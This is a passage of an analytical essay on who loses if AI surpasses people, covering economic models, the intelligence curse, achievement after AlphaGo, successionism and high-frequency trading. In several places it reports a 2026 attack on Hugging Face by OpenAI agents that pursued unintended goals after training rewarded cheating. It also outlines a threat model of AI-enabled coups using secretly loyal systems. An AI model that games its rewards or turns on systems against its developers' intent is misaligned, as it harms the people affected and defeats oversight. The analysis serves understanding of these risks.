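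The attack is evidence that AI systems can acquire goals nobody intended, but it is much weaker evidence that people won't be able to correct them.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that fears of this kind confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He describes intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, and says it doesn't supply the end. Intelligence and the wish to dominate go together in humans because evolution is competitive, and Pinker thinks people who fear AI are projecting their own psychology onto it.

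But Bostrom also starts from the premise that intelligence and goals are separate. He draws the opposite conclusion because his argument requires only a goal that more resources would help achieve, not a wish to dominate. The attack on Hugging Face fits his argument better than it fits a lust for power. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

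Pinker also found it implausible that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world yet stupid enough to do so by misunderstanding its instructions. This is a fair objection to stories in which a machine takes a careless instruction too literally. But it doesn't apply to a machine that understands what people want and pursues something else, as many of the agents in July did.

Grace's objections are harder to answer, because she questions the strength of each step in the argument. She accepts that businesses will want AI that pursues goals, but doubts that they will want a relentless maximiser, since employers generally prefer people who follow rules to people who advance the company in unforeseen ways. In 2022 she imagined useful AI systems that ran on something like a large set of habits and never looked for strange new ways to reach their goals. The agents of 2026 did find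 some very strange ways, but their goals were short-term, which supports another of her points. Someone who wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources for better chess, and an AI whose goals end with its current task may have little reason to take over the world.

She also doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image generators learn what human faces look like from examples, and they rarely leave out the nose. Perhaps AI could learn human values about as well. One difference is that photographs of faces show what faces look like, whereas a reward for completing a task may also reward cheating. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the attack, and that training had reinforced it. The developers seem to have taught the model to cheat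 without knowing it.

On the gorilla comparison, Grace argues that humans owe their power mainly to accumulated knowledge and cooperation, rather than to individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. So an AI somewhat smarter than a person wouldn't automatically have the power of a whole society. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing accumulated knowledge and at coordinating, and the message board somewhat supports her guess.

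Grace's most awkward objection is that the argument seems to apply to corporations too. They pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and they can do things far beyond any individual. They cause real problems, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made of people, who can hold them back. If that restraint is what has kept corporations tolerable, her comparison gives some support to the argument about gradual disempowerment, because AI would remove it by replacing the employees who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

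Grace concluded that the danger was a reasonable concern, but couldn't see how anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. The events of 2026 weaken a few of her objections but leave that judgement mostly intact. They don't settle how much easier it would be for an AI to take control than to get what it wants by ordinary means, and the argument that AI would cause human extinction depends almost entirely on that.

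### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They see it as a "normal" technology, meaning a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will unfold over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

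Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their case on the difference between inventing something and getting people to use it. Jotwell, a journal of scholarly reviews, explains the difference using a new language model, which is an invention. Somebody then has to turn it into a useful product, such as a better tool for legal research, and law firms have to adopt it. Adoption is the slowest stage, which gives institutions time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence could make matters worse.

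*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, denies that advanced AI will spread slowly or that progress has strict speed limits. It also doubts that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems whose goals are bad.

The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for each side. The remedies OpenAI describes, such as monitoring and better isolation, are ordinary, as one would hope with a normal technology. But about 95 percent of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face hadn't adopted this model, and slow adoption by law firms and hospitals offers no protection against a model that does damage from inside the laboratory.

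Slow adoption is a better answer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment, which could easily take decades. More time gives people more chances to object, but it doesn't change the incentives for companies and governments to replace them. Resilience also needs funding, which governments have so far been reluctant to provide, as a later essay from the same side, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, concedes. They have been reluctant even though they still depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and votes.

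## The view that the owners of AI gain and most others lose

On the ownership view, the group that loses is most of humanity, and even the clients who buy AI's work may gain very little.

In the example of the ten translators, the AI's owner charged the clients only its cost of 20. Suppose the owner charges 380 instead. The clients used to pay 400, so they gain 20, and the owner gains 360. The translators still lose 150. The net gain is 20 + 360 − 150 = 230, as before.

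The change passes the compensation test by the same margin, but the clients now gain too little to compensate the translators, and only the owner could do so. If the same thing happened in every trade, most people would lose, because the clients of one trade are the workers of another, and they would lose more in pay than they saved from slightly lower prices.

But a price of 380 comes to 38 for one translator's work, and a translator who can earn only 25 elsewhere would gladly do that work for 30. The price therefore can't stay above 250 unless the owner can deter her by threatening to match any offer, or clients insist on the AI because it is better. At 250, the clients gain 150 and the translators lose 150, so together they are as well off as before, and the owner keeps the whole surplus of 230. An owner can thus take all the gains, but will find it hard to make other people poorer as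 a group while they can still trade with one another as before.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) gives a similar result for a whole economy. Restrepo assumes that the world's computing power keeps growing without limit and that some finite amount of it can do any kind of work that people do, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He includes physical work, where computers would control machinery, and even therapy, because he thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch.

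Some work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Restrepo calls this bottleneck work, and his examples include producing food and energy, doing science and defending the country. Other work, which he calls supplementary, can stay at the same level without limiting growth, and he suggests crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and possibly academic economics. In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but people alone may still do some of the supplementary work.

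This seems to contradict the argument from comparative advantage, according to which people and machines should each specialise. Restrepo answers that computing power grows while the supply of human skill stays fixed. If only people produced food, food would stay scarce while everything else became plentiful, and it would soon be worth using machines for food too.

From then on, a worker's labor is worth only the computing power it saves. This is why the ten translators could charge only 2 each if they stayed in the trade. People who do supplementary work that machines don't do earn even less than a machine would cost, because otherwise a machine would replace them.

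Let *Q* be the computing power of all the machines, and *H* the computing power it would take to replicate everything people do. Then

labour's share of income ≤ *H* / (*Q* + *H*).

Suppose *H* is 100, machines can do every job, and each unit of computing power produces one unit of output. When *Q* is 100, output is 200 and workers receive 50 percent of it. Their share falls to 10 percent when *Q* reaches 900 and output reaches 1,000, and to 1 percent when *Q* reaches 9,900. Their total pay stays at 100, so they are no poorer, but all the growth goes to the owners of computing power.

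Restrepo estimates the world's current computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. If replicating a person's work takes as much computing power as their brain has, *H* for eight billion people is at least 8 × 10²⁴. The world's computing power would have to double about 13 times to match that, or 23 times using the higher estimate for the brain. Until it gets close, the formula hardly limits labour's share. But a machine may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does, so the limit could affect some workers, probably including translators, long before others. Restrepo thinks computing power could reach 10⁵⁴ in the very long run, which would make labour's share practically zero on any of these estimates.

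Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and work as before, so they would stay outside it only if they earned at least as much there. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land and energy, its members have to compete for them with the owners of data centres. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor", he writes, though some people own much more land than others.

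The proof is about total wages, so the wages of a particular group of workers can still fall. If progress in algorithms determines how fast automation proceeds, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task for which it was useful. Still, the model supports a milder claim than the ownership view, because owners of computing power end up with nearly all the income but most other people don't necessarily lose anything they had.

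Other economic work disputes the assumption that computing power can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers how machines struggle with physical skills that come easily to people. If physical tasks remain a bottleneck, labour's share of income stays above zero however much computing power grows. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that growth will depend on people checking what machines produce, and that "humans will indeed be missed". Physical work and checking would both keep labour valuable for a time. Physical work would protect far more people, but only until robots improve.

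### The intelligence curse

At the end of his paper, Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI nobody would miss us. He is worried about meaning and purpose, but workers would also lose the bargaining power they get from being able to strike, because the economy would no longer depend on their work.

The political version of the ownership view starts from that loss of power. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the owners of AGI to neglect ordinary people, as rulers who live on oil revenue often do. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison in their account of gradual disempowerment, but Drago and Laine expect a few people to remain in charge, at least for a while.

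Drago and Laine argue that the owners would still have buyers if everyone else were poor, because they could trade land, energy, chips and robots with one another. Someone who wants to colonise Mars with his own machines doesn't need customers at all. Similarly, they argue that even if parents always want human teachers, that won't keep teachers employed if parents have no money and the state has no reason to fund schools.

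But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar natural resource incomes of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each country had its own autocrat, in power since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would have much less to fear.

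A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of its other examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are better matched but are still only two countries. The same reader thought *The Intelligence Curse* assumed that a handful of owners with roughly equal AGIs would stay in place indefinitely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Carvalho, is more cautious about the likelihood. It treats the concentration of the world economy and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an improbable but very bad outcome.

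### Seizing power

A small group might use AI to take over a state before everyone else loses their economic value. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. A leader who had replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. Someone at an AI company could also secretly train systems to be loyal to him before an army or government adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for planning and hacking. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to check models for hidden loyalties and ensure that no small group has sole access to the most dangerous capabilities.

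Nobody has seized a state this way, so the evidence is indirect. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that it would be rash to rely on AI soldiers to behave morally. But OpenAI owned the agents involved and hadn't told them to attack anyone. An aspiring dictator would need better control of his AI systems than OpenAI had. Without it, he could lose along with everyone else, as people who hold the whole-humanity view expect.

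### Whose future "humanity" means

The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the way people talk about humanity in these debates. In a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres distinguishes two meanings of "existential risk". Most people take it to mean that everyone might die. The technical sense covers anything that would stop humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential, which many people who use the term this way think includes colonising space and creating enormous numbers of digital people. Bostrom once described the goal as getting close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

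Torres argues that this is a narrow, Western idea of the future, and that its supporters hardly consider what others, such as Muslims or disabled people, might want. Almost every utopia leaves somebody out, and Torres thinks most of humanity would lose if this one came true.

The essay also cites a company OpenAI hired to prepare training data, which paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The work traumatised some of them. These workers were harmed while helping to build AI, not because it had outperformed them, so the subgroup view does not count them among the losers.

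Torres is right to ask whose future people have in mind. In Restrepo's model, society as a whole gets richer, but nearly all the income goes to the owners of computing power, so "society gets richer" poorly describes the outcome for everyone else. But Torres gives little argument that most people would lose, and the complaint about utopias doesn't apply to extinction in the ordinary sense, since the gorilla problem would arise even if nobody wanted to colonise space. Torres agrees that everyone should care about that kind of extinction, but doubts that anyone has explained how AI would cause it.

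### Falling prices and open models

Unlike oil, an AI model loses much of its value once a competitor offers something equally good for less. So far, competitors have done this quickly. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). By December 2024, Phi 4 scored better for 12 cents per million. Depending on the test and the level of performance, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year.

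Those figures end in early 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, roughly five- to tenfold a year. It also noted that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from models that cost more to run. So the price of matching last year's AI falls quickly, but the best AI can still be expensive.

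Competition also comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. An open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from the previous August. The real gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* reports that it is almost twice as large as public tests show. According to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, prices for open models have fallen more slowly than prices overall, but cheap open models may have forced the makers of closed ones to charge less.

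Suppose the amounts in the translators example are yearly, and a competitor with the same costs catches up after four months. The owner makes 120 in that time, a third of 360. Then the price falls to 20, and the clients get the whole saving. This reply to the ownership view works even if workers have no bargaining power, because companies cut prices to take customers from one another. But it requires people to have money to spend.

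But competition helps people only as buyers. The translators lose 150 whether the price is 380 or 20. Cheaper AI also lowers the most anyone can earn by doing the same work as the AI, so although falling prices are a good argument against monopoly, they hurt people who have only their labour to sell.

Open models don't give everyone a share of the computing power. People may be able to copy a model for free, but they still have to pay for the chips and electricity to run it, and in Restrepo's economic model the income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Competition between developers might just move the profits to chipmakers and the owners of data centres. Competition is also weak protection against a coup, because even a four-month lead might be enough for one, and comparing released models doesn't reveal how far ahead a company's secret models are.

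### Taxes and shared ownership

A government could repay the translators out of the gains, whether the owner or the clients receive them. The 150 needed is about 42 percent of the owner's profit if the owner charges 380, or about 39 percent of what the clients save if competition has brought the price down to 20. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Norway does something similar with its oil money. Its national fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person.

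This reply depends on bargaining power much more than price competition does. Drago and Laine point out that a state which taxes AI heavily to pay everyone an income could fall behind states that don't. People who live on such an income also can't strike if the government cuts it. Shares in data centres might be safer than a yearly payment, because taking away property is usually harder than cutting a benefit. But shares have value only while courts enforce the owners' rights. Either arrangement would be easier to secure while employers and governments still need people's work.

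People who lose their bargaining power at work would still have their votes, and they would far outnumber the owners of AI. In a democracy that functions well, that may be enough to protect them. Rich democracies already spend a great deal on pensioners, who can't strike either. But those governments still depend on younger workers, and no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy when its government needs hardly anyone's work.

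## Whether being surpassed is a harm in itself

Suppose AI does nothing that people would object to on reflection, and governments share the gains so that nobody is poor. The philosopher Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, asks whether we should want to live in such a world even if the transition harmed no one. The ten translators would have lost their work but not their income. If being surpassed still harms them, they must be losing something other than money.

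When AI surpasses a translator, one possible loss is positional, meaning only that she has been overtaken. She might also lose the chance to achieve anything difficult, her usefulness to other people, or the sense that her life has a point. People often lose these together, but a person can lose one without the others. A retired surgeon keeps her achievements and reputation although no patient needs her any more, and a mediocre plumber is useful without ever having had a high rank to lose.

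### Losing first place

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". The politics of Korean Go may also have influenced his decision.

In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brett Karlan doubts that Lee lost much of value. If only five people in the universe played Go, all of them badly, the best of them would be the greatest player of all time, but that would be worth very little. A champion's career is valuable mostly because of the games. Karlan adds that nobody thinks less of Usain Bolt because a fighter jet would easily beat him over 400 metres.

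One could reply that thinking matters more to us than running, and that people were used to losing races to animals and cars but not to losing at thought. Karlan answers that it is good to develop the abilities characteristic of human beings, whether or not anyone else has them. If we discovered aliens who reasoned as well as we do, reasoning would be just as worthwhile for us as before.

This seems right about the value of playing Go, but it won't necessarily console Lee. He wanted to be the best and can't be, even if philosophers think he should have wanted something else. But very few people are in his position. A club player already loses to thousands of people, so AlphaGo only adds one more opponent she can't beat. Turing thought the whole species would feel humbled, and perhaps it would, but Karlan's argument implies that most people would lose little besides the belief that humans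 outperform machines.

### Difficulty and achievement

Losing the ability to achieve things would be more serious. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top isn't. Winning the lottery isn't one either, according to *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, because it depends on luck rather than skill, even though it is extremely hard to do.

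Bradford thinks difficulty is part of what makes achievements valuable. If two people write equally good novels, but only one had to overcome great obstacles, her novel is the more valuable achievement. Bradford argues that exercising our rational will is good in itself, and harder tasks make us exercise it more.

On this account, a machine can reduce the value of what people do by making it easy. Danaher and Sven Nyholm call this the "achievement gap" and are mainly worried about its effect on work. A worker who used to help build a car may end up following a machine's instructions and cleaning its sensors. She has then done less to be proud of, even if the cars are better.

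Karlan has two replies. First, people can move on to harder things, since most human skills are nowhere near their physical limits. An AI tutor that makes it easier to reach today's standard in Go also lets the best players go beyond it. Second, difficulty may not matter as much as Bradford thinks. Karlan borrows an example from Hirji about a brother and sister, both gifted poets in Elizabethan England. The brother has every opportunity and writes great poems, while the sister must fit her writing around housework and writes worse ones. Her poems are harder to write, but it would be strange to tell her that this makes up for the better poems she was kept from writing.

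The second reply works against anyone who thinks that harder is always better. The first works only if people have something to move on to. In a game, the rules can exclude AI, so there is always a harder opponent or a better move to find. But if a translator moves on to harder texts, AI may already have translated them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether AlphaGo achieved anything, though neither view diminishes what a person achieves by playing well. *Artificial achievements* (2023), by Phillip Hintikka Kieval, argues that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines it. But Bradford traces the value of achievements to human capacities, so if the victory counts, some achievements might have no value. Karlan thinks the win probably wasn't an achievement, because AlphaGo could play millions of practice games and nothing about Go was difficult for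 it in any obvious sense.

### Go and chess after the machines

There is good evidence about how Go players responded to being surpassed. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, a superhuman Go program, simulate 10,000 continuations for each move (58 billion in total), then scored each move by comparing its chance of winning with that of the program's best alternative.

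The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first one that produces a sequence not found earlier in the study's records. Before these programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

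Go players probably didn't improve just by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the rest had improved in a similar way. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where players could hardly have known the right answers by heart, since 99 percent of openings were historically new by move 21. Players even responded better immediately after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred move.

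The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so another change in Go around the same time could explain part of the improvement. But a coincidence seems unlikely after such a long flat period. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), also found that Go players adapted to AI, and suggests that people make better decisions when they can observe the AI's reasoning.

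These results count against Mudd's fear that AI's shortcuts will weaken our capacity to learn. She values learning for the character it builds as well as for the knowledge. Go professionals seem to have learned more once the shortcuts existed, and Lee once said that AlphaGo made him realise he had to study Go more. But professionals have to play their matches without the program, so they have much more reason to learn from it than a student who can hand in its answer.

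Chess players have lived with this longer, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Karlan cites a 2020 report that chess had never been more popular, judging by registrations on the largest chess website. Registrations that year are an imperfect measure, because lockdowns kept people at home with little to do. But people clearly didn't give up chess in the two decades after computers surpassed them. Grandmasters still compete for large prizes and have adopted new openings from the programs. Many people now play very fast chess, which offers a fresh challenge when slow games end in too many draws.

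### Why games are a poor guide to work

People watch chess tournaments to see human beings compete under pressure. Few of them watch programs play each other, although the programs play much better and their games are free to watch. Patients, by contrast, want to be cured and would accept a cure from a machine. Tournament organisers can therefore ban computers without taking away what spectators come to see, but a hospital that banned a better diagnostic program to preserve its doctors' achievements would be giving its patients worse care.

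Karlan's own example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Predicting them used to take skill and ingenuity. People could still learn to do it and take pride in it, as they might in playing Go. But universities paid biologists for this skill because other scientists needed the results. Once a program supplies those results, universities have little reason to keep paying, and the skill may survive as a hobby, without laboratories or students.

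He thinks this kind of displacement is the real threat to achievement, and that it will be worst in unequal societies. Someone with money can buy better AI tools and more time to train, so other fields could become like motor racing, where success depends heavily on who can afford the car. That is a good reason to worry about who gets access. But this harm could largely disappear in a world that provided for everyone, so it doesn't come from being surpassed in itself.

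### Living without being useful

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks it is bad for most people who do it. He worries more about machines taking over everything else that matters, such as discovering truths and solving social problems. People would enjoy the results, but their actions would no longer have much effect on what happened in the world.

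His preferred solution is a life built around games and other low-stakes pursuits. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Chess players already show that people can care a great deal about obstacles they know are unnecessary.

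Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which technology makes leisure pointless too. People exercise partly to be fit, but a drug could make them fit. Parents might find that a robot looked after their child better than they did. Bostrom thinks a good deal could remain even then, including pleasure, rich experiences, activities done for their own sake and goals people set for themselves. Some purposes also require a particular person, such as keeping a promise to attend a friend's wedding, which a machine cannot do for you.

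Games can replace the challenge of work but not its usefulness. A doctor who takes up chess has difficult problems to solve again, but solving them doesn't make anyone better. If machines cure people better than she does, she can keep doing it only if some patients accept worse treatment. Her loss is real, but it is hard to separate from the patients' gain, and most people would probably think the exchange worth making. The loss would be harder to accept if everybody stopped being useful in this way, even to their friends and families.

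### Needing one another

*Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence* predicts something like this. It expects the most significant effects of AI to come from superintelligent tools that "serve human interests too well". People who can get what they want from such tools need one another less. The paper dismisses the picture of AI as an alien species that threatens human survival.

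Even small kinds of help matter here. Littlejohn writes in *Let Me Google that For You* that looking up a fact mid-conversation can miss the point of talking. Asking a friend to explain something shows respect for what he knows. Littlejohn thinks people need to feel needed, and that they get most of the meaning in their work from moments when somebody needs them.

People can end up worse off from using AI even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose two colleagues start taking their questions to an AI system instead of to each other. Each gains 1 unit from the better answers but loses 2 because the other no longer comes to her for help, so both end up 1 unit worse off. Each is still right to use the AI, because her loss depends on what her colleague does. They could agree to keep asking each other, but someone who knows that her colleague is asking out of kindness may not feel needed.

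If the numbers are close to that, almost everyone loses, since nearly everybody both gives and receives help. Each answer from the AI helps the person who asked for it, and the harm comes only from the combined effect of all the answers. But the numbers could easily be different. Pensions made old people less dependent on their children, and earning their own wages made it easier for women to leave bad husbands. People often want company without wanting to depend on it, and they may still enjoy each other's conversation when they no longer need each other's help.

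Friendship may also be harder to replace than advice. In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius says that in an ideal friendship, people care about each other for their own sake. Present chatbots can't care about us, she says, so they can't be ideal friends. But she grants that less than ideal friendships can be good for us, and a chatbot may only have to compete with the friends people actually have. Fisher, in *What if AI always wins?*, reports that 18 percent of young adults say they have no close friends, and only 12 percent of neighbours help each other at least once a week. She thinks AI could win partly because people are getting worse at connecting. AI didn't start that problem, and a chatbot may be an improvement for someone with no friends at all.

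### AI as humanity's successor

Some people think that machines should surpass us, or at least that we have no good reason to mind. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that future human-level AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants, and he says most of these have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now giving AI systems human habits and values, such as laughter, friendship, law and curiosity, and those systems will pass them on to the systems they build. He concludes that people who fear AI because it is strange are treating their own descendants as rivals.

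Hanson compares being surpassed by AI to space travel. People in space could one day outnumber those on Earth and kill them, but he thinks it would be a mistake to stop anyone from leaving Earth for that reason, since the people in space would be our descendants too.

If Hanson is right, being surpassed might not even be a positional loss, because parents are usually pleased when their children do better than they did. But *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses him of a basic confusion, and his wide sense of "genes" hides an important difference. A child gets her DNA from two particular people, whereas an AI system learns from the writing of millions, most of whom would not recognise it as family. Hanson also appeals to what natural selection favours, but that doesn't settle what we should value. Using contraception, for example, isn't a mistake just because natural selection works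 against it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs Hanson's argument. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both, and concludes that the extra fear is only prejudice in favour of one's own group. Carlsmith points out that the argument depends almost entirely on this denial. A parent whose children want to kill her has a reason to fear them besides prejudice. Hanson defended the denial in 2023 partly by saying that developers monitor and test AI agents frequently and in great detail, but the attack on Hugging Face has made that harder to believe.

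Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), considers succession by AI inevitable. He argues that nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence works and going beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then tend to gain resources and power. In an interview that Faggella titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Sutton discusses what a worthy successor to humanity might be. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he repeatedly says that futures dominated by AI can be good or bad and that we should steer towards good ones. That advice assumes people have some control, and if they can choose among successors, they may also be able to delay or refuse succession.

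Expecting humanity to lose its leading place is also different from welcoming it. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture, an OpenAI employee speaking in a personal capacity says that many people in technology quietly expect the end of human primacy, but does not call this a positive vision. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the technology should give all humans more agency. Hanson and Sutton could reply that future minds matter as well as present ones. That is a reason to care how the successors' lives go, but it doesn't show that people now alive would lose nothing by giving way to them.

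## Finance: what markets run by AI deliver, and to whom

The 2014 article by Hawking and his co-authors put beating the financial markets first on its list. Every purchase is also somebody's sale, so a trader who beats the market takes money from other traders. Other people can be affected too, because most people depend on financial markets without ever trading in them, through a pension, a mortgage or the price of bread. Whether AI's success in finance serves human values depends largely on what it does to those people.

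### What markets are for

Financial markets share out risk, give people information and move savings to where someone can use them well. In spring, for example, a wheat farmer can sell part of her harvest in advance at a fixed price, so that a speculator bears the risk of the price falling. That price also helps her decide whether to plant wheat or something else. If she needs a tractor, a bank can lend her money that other people have saved.

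In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech giving his personal views, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, described a market as a system that turns news into prices. Prices come out roughly right even if traders care only about making money. Some error remains because traders overlook some information, and some have to buy or sell for reasons unrelated to what an asset is worth.

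Even a price that is right in this sense reflects only part of what people value. Korinek points out that prices reflect some ethical values, since the market will supply eggs from well-kept hens if enough customers demand them. But customers can respond only to what they know about, and prices leave out whatever nobody trades, such as the damage a factory does to a river. Korinek also calls markets "oblivious to questions of inequality".

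A rich person's wishes affect prices more than a poor person's. If a hungry family can pay at most 5 for a sack of grain and the owner of a racing stable will pay 20, the stable owner gets the grain. An AI system that predicted grain prices perfectly would not change this, and might even speed up the delivery to the stable. So when AI makes prices more accurate, it usually helps people, but it helps them more if they have money to spend.

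### Learning that a harvest has failed

An AI system might use satellite photographs to predict in June that a wheat harvest will fail. If it then bought wheat, the price would rise weeks before the official figures came out. Merchants would keep more of their stock for the winter, bakers would look for substitutes, and farmers in the other hemisphere would plant more, making the shortage milder. The people who sold wheat to the system too cheaply would lose money, but people who eat bread would gain.

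People benefit from having time to act on the information. If the system had learned of the failure only a day before everyone else, it could still have made a large profit, but hardly anyone could have planted or saved more wheat as a result.

Hall uses the term "value traders" for traders who look for this kind of information, and contrasts them with those who try to predict what others will buy and sell. If a share is already too cheap but a large fund still has to sell more of it, a trader of the second kind will sell too, pushing the price even further below what the company is worth. The two strategies can be equally clever and profitable, so we can't tell from AI's trading profits whether it is making prices more or less accurate.

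Hall sees no reason why AI couldn't one day match a brilliant human value trader. Investors move their money to whoever earns the best returns, so human traders would soon have no money to manage in any area where AI outperformed them. He has already seen this happen in fast trading. Early in his career, he would prepare several trades before the release of American employment figures, then rush to carry out the one that fitted the news. He says no sensible human now thinks they can make money that way.

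### Races for public news

The computers that replaced these traders now compete on speed. When the price of an American share index changes in Chicago, the prices of related investments around the world are out of date. The first computer to reach one of these old prices can trade at it before whoever offered it can cancel. All the competing computers receive the same news, so the winner adds no information. It only updates the market price a few millionths of a second sooner, which doesn't help a baker or a farmer.

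*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange data from 2015, long before current AI. Ordinary trading records leave out failed attempts, so they include the winner's trade but no evidence that others were racing for it. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the exchange, including those that arrived too late.

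The winning computer most often beat the next one by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading in those shares. A typical race was worth only about £2, but there were so many that Aquilina and colleagues estimated their total value across the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year ($2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they defined a race). Six firms won 82 percent of the races.

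The winner of each race gains what whoever posted the old price loses, and firms use up real resources competing for that gain. They pay for microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next door to exchanges, and they hire talented people to save another microsecond. Much of this spending only cancels out what their rivals spend. The races fail the compensation test because, after these expenses, the winners gain less than the losers lose.

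Exchanges could largely prevent this. They process orders one at a time in order of arrival, so somebody wins even when everyone reacts equally fast. If an exchange instead collected orders for a short interval and processed them together, being a millionth of a second ahead would seldom matter. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 percent. They also say that the switch from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall. The waste therefore comes from the exchanges' rules, and bringing back human traders to remove it would make trading more expensive.

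### Traders that learn not to compete

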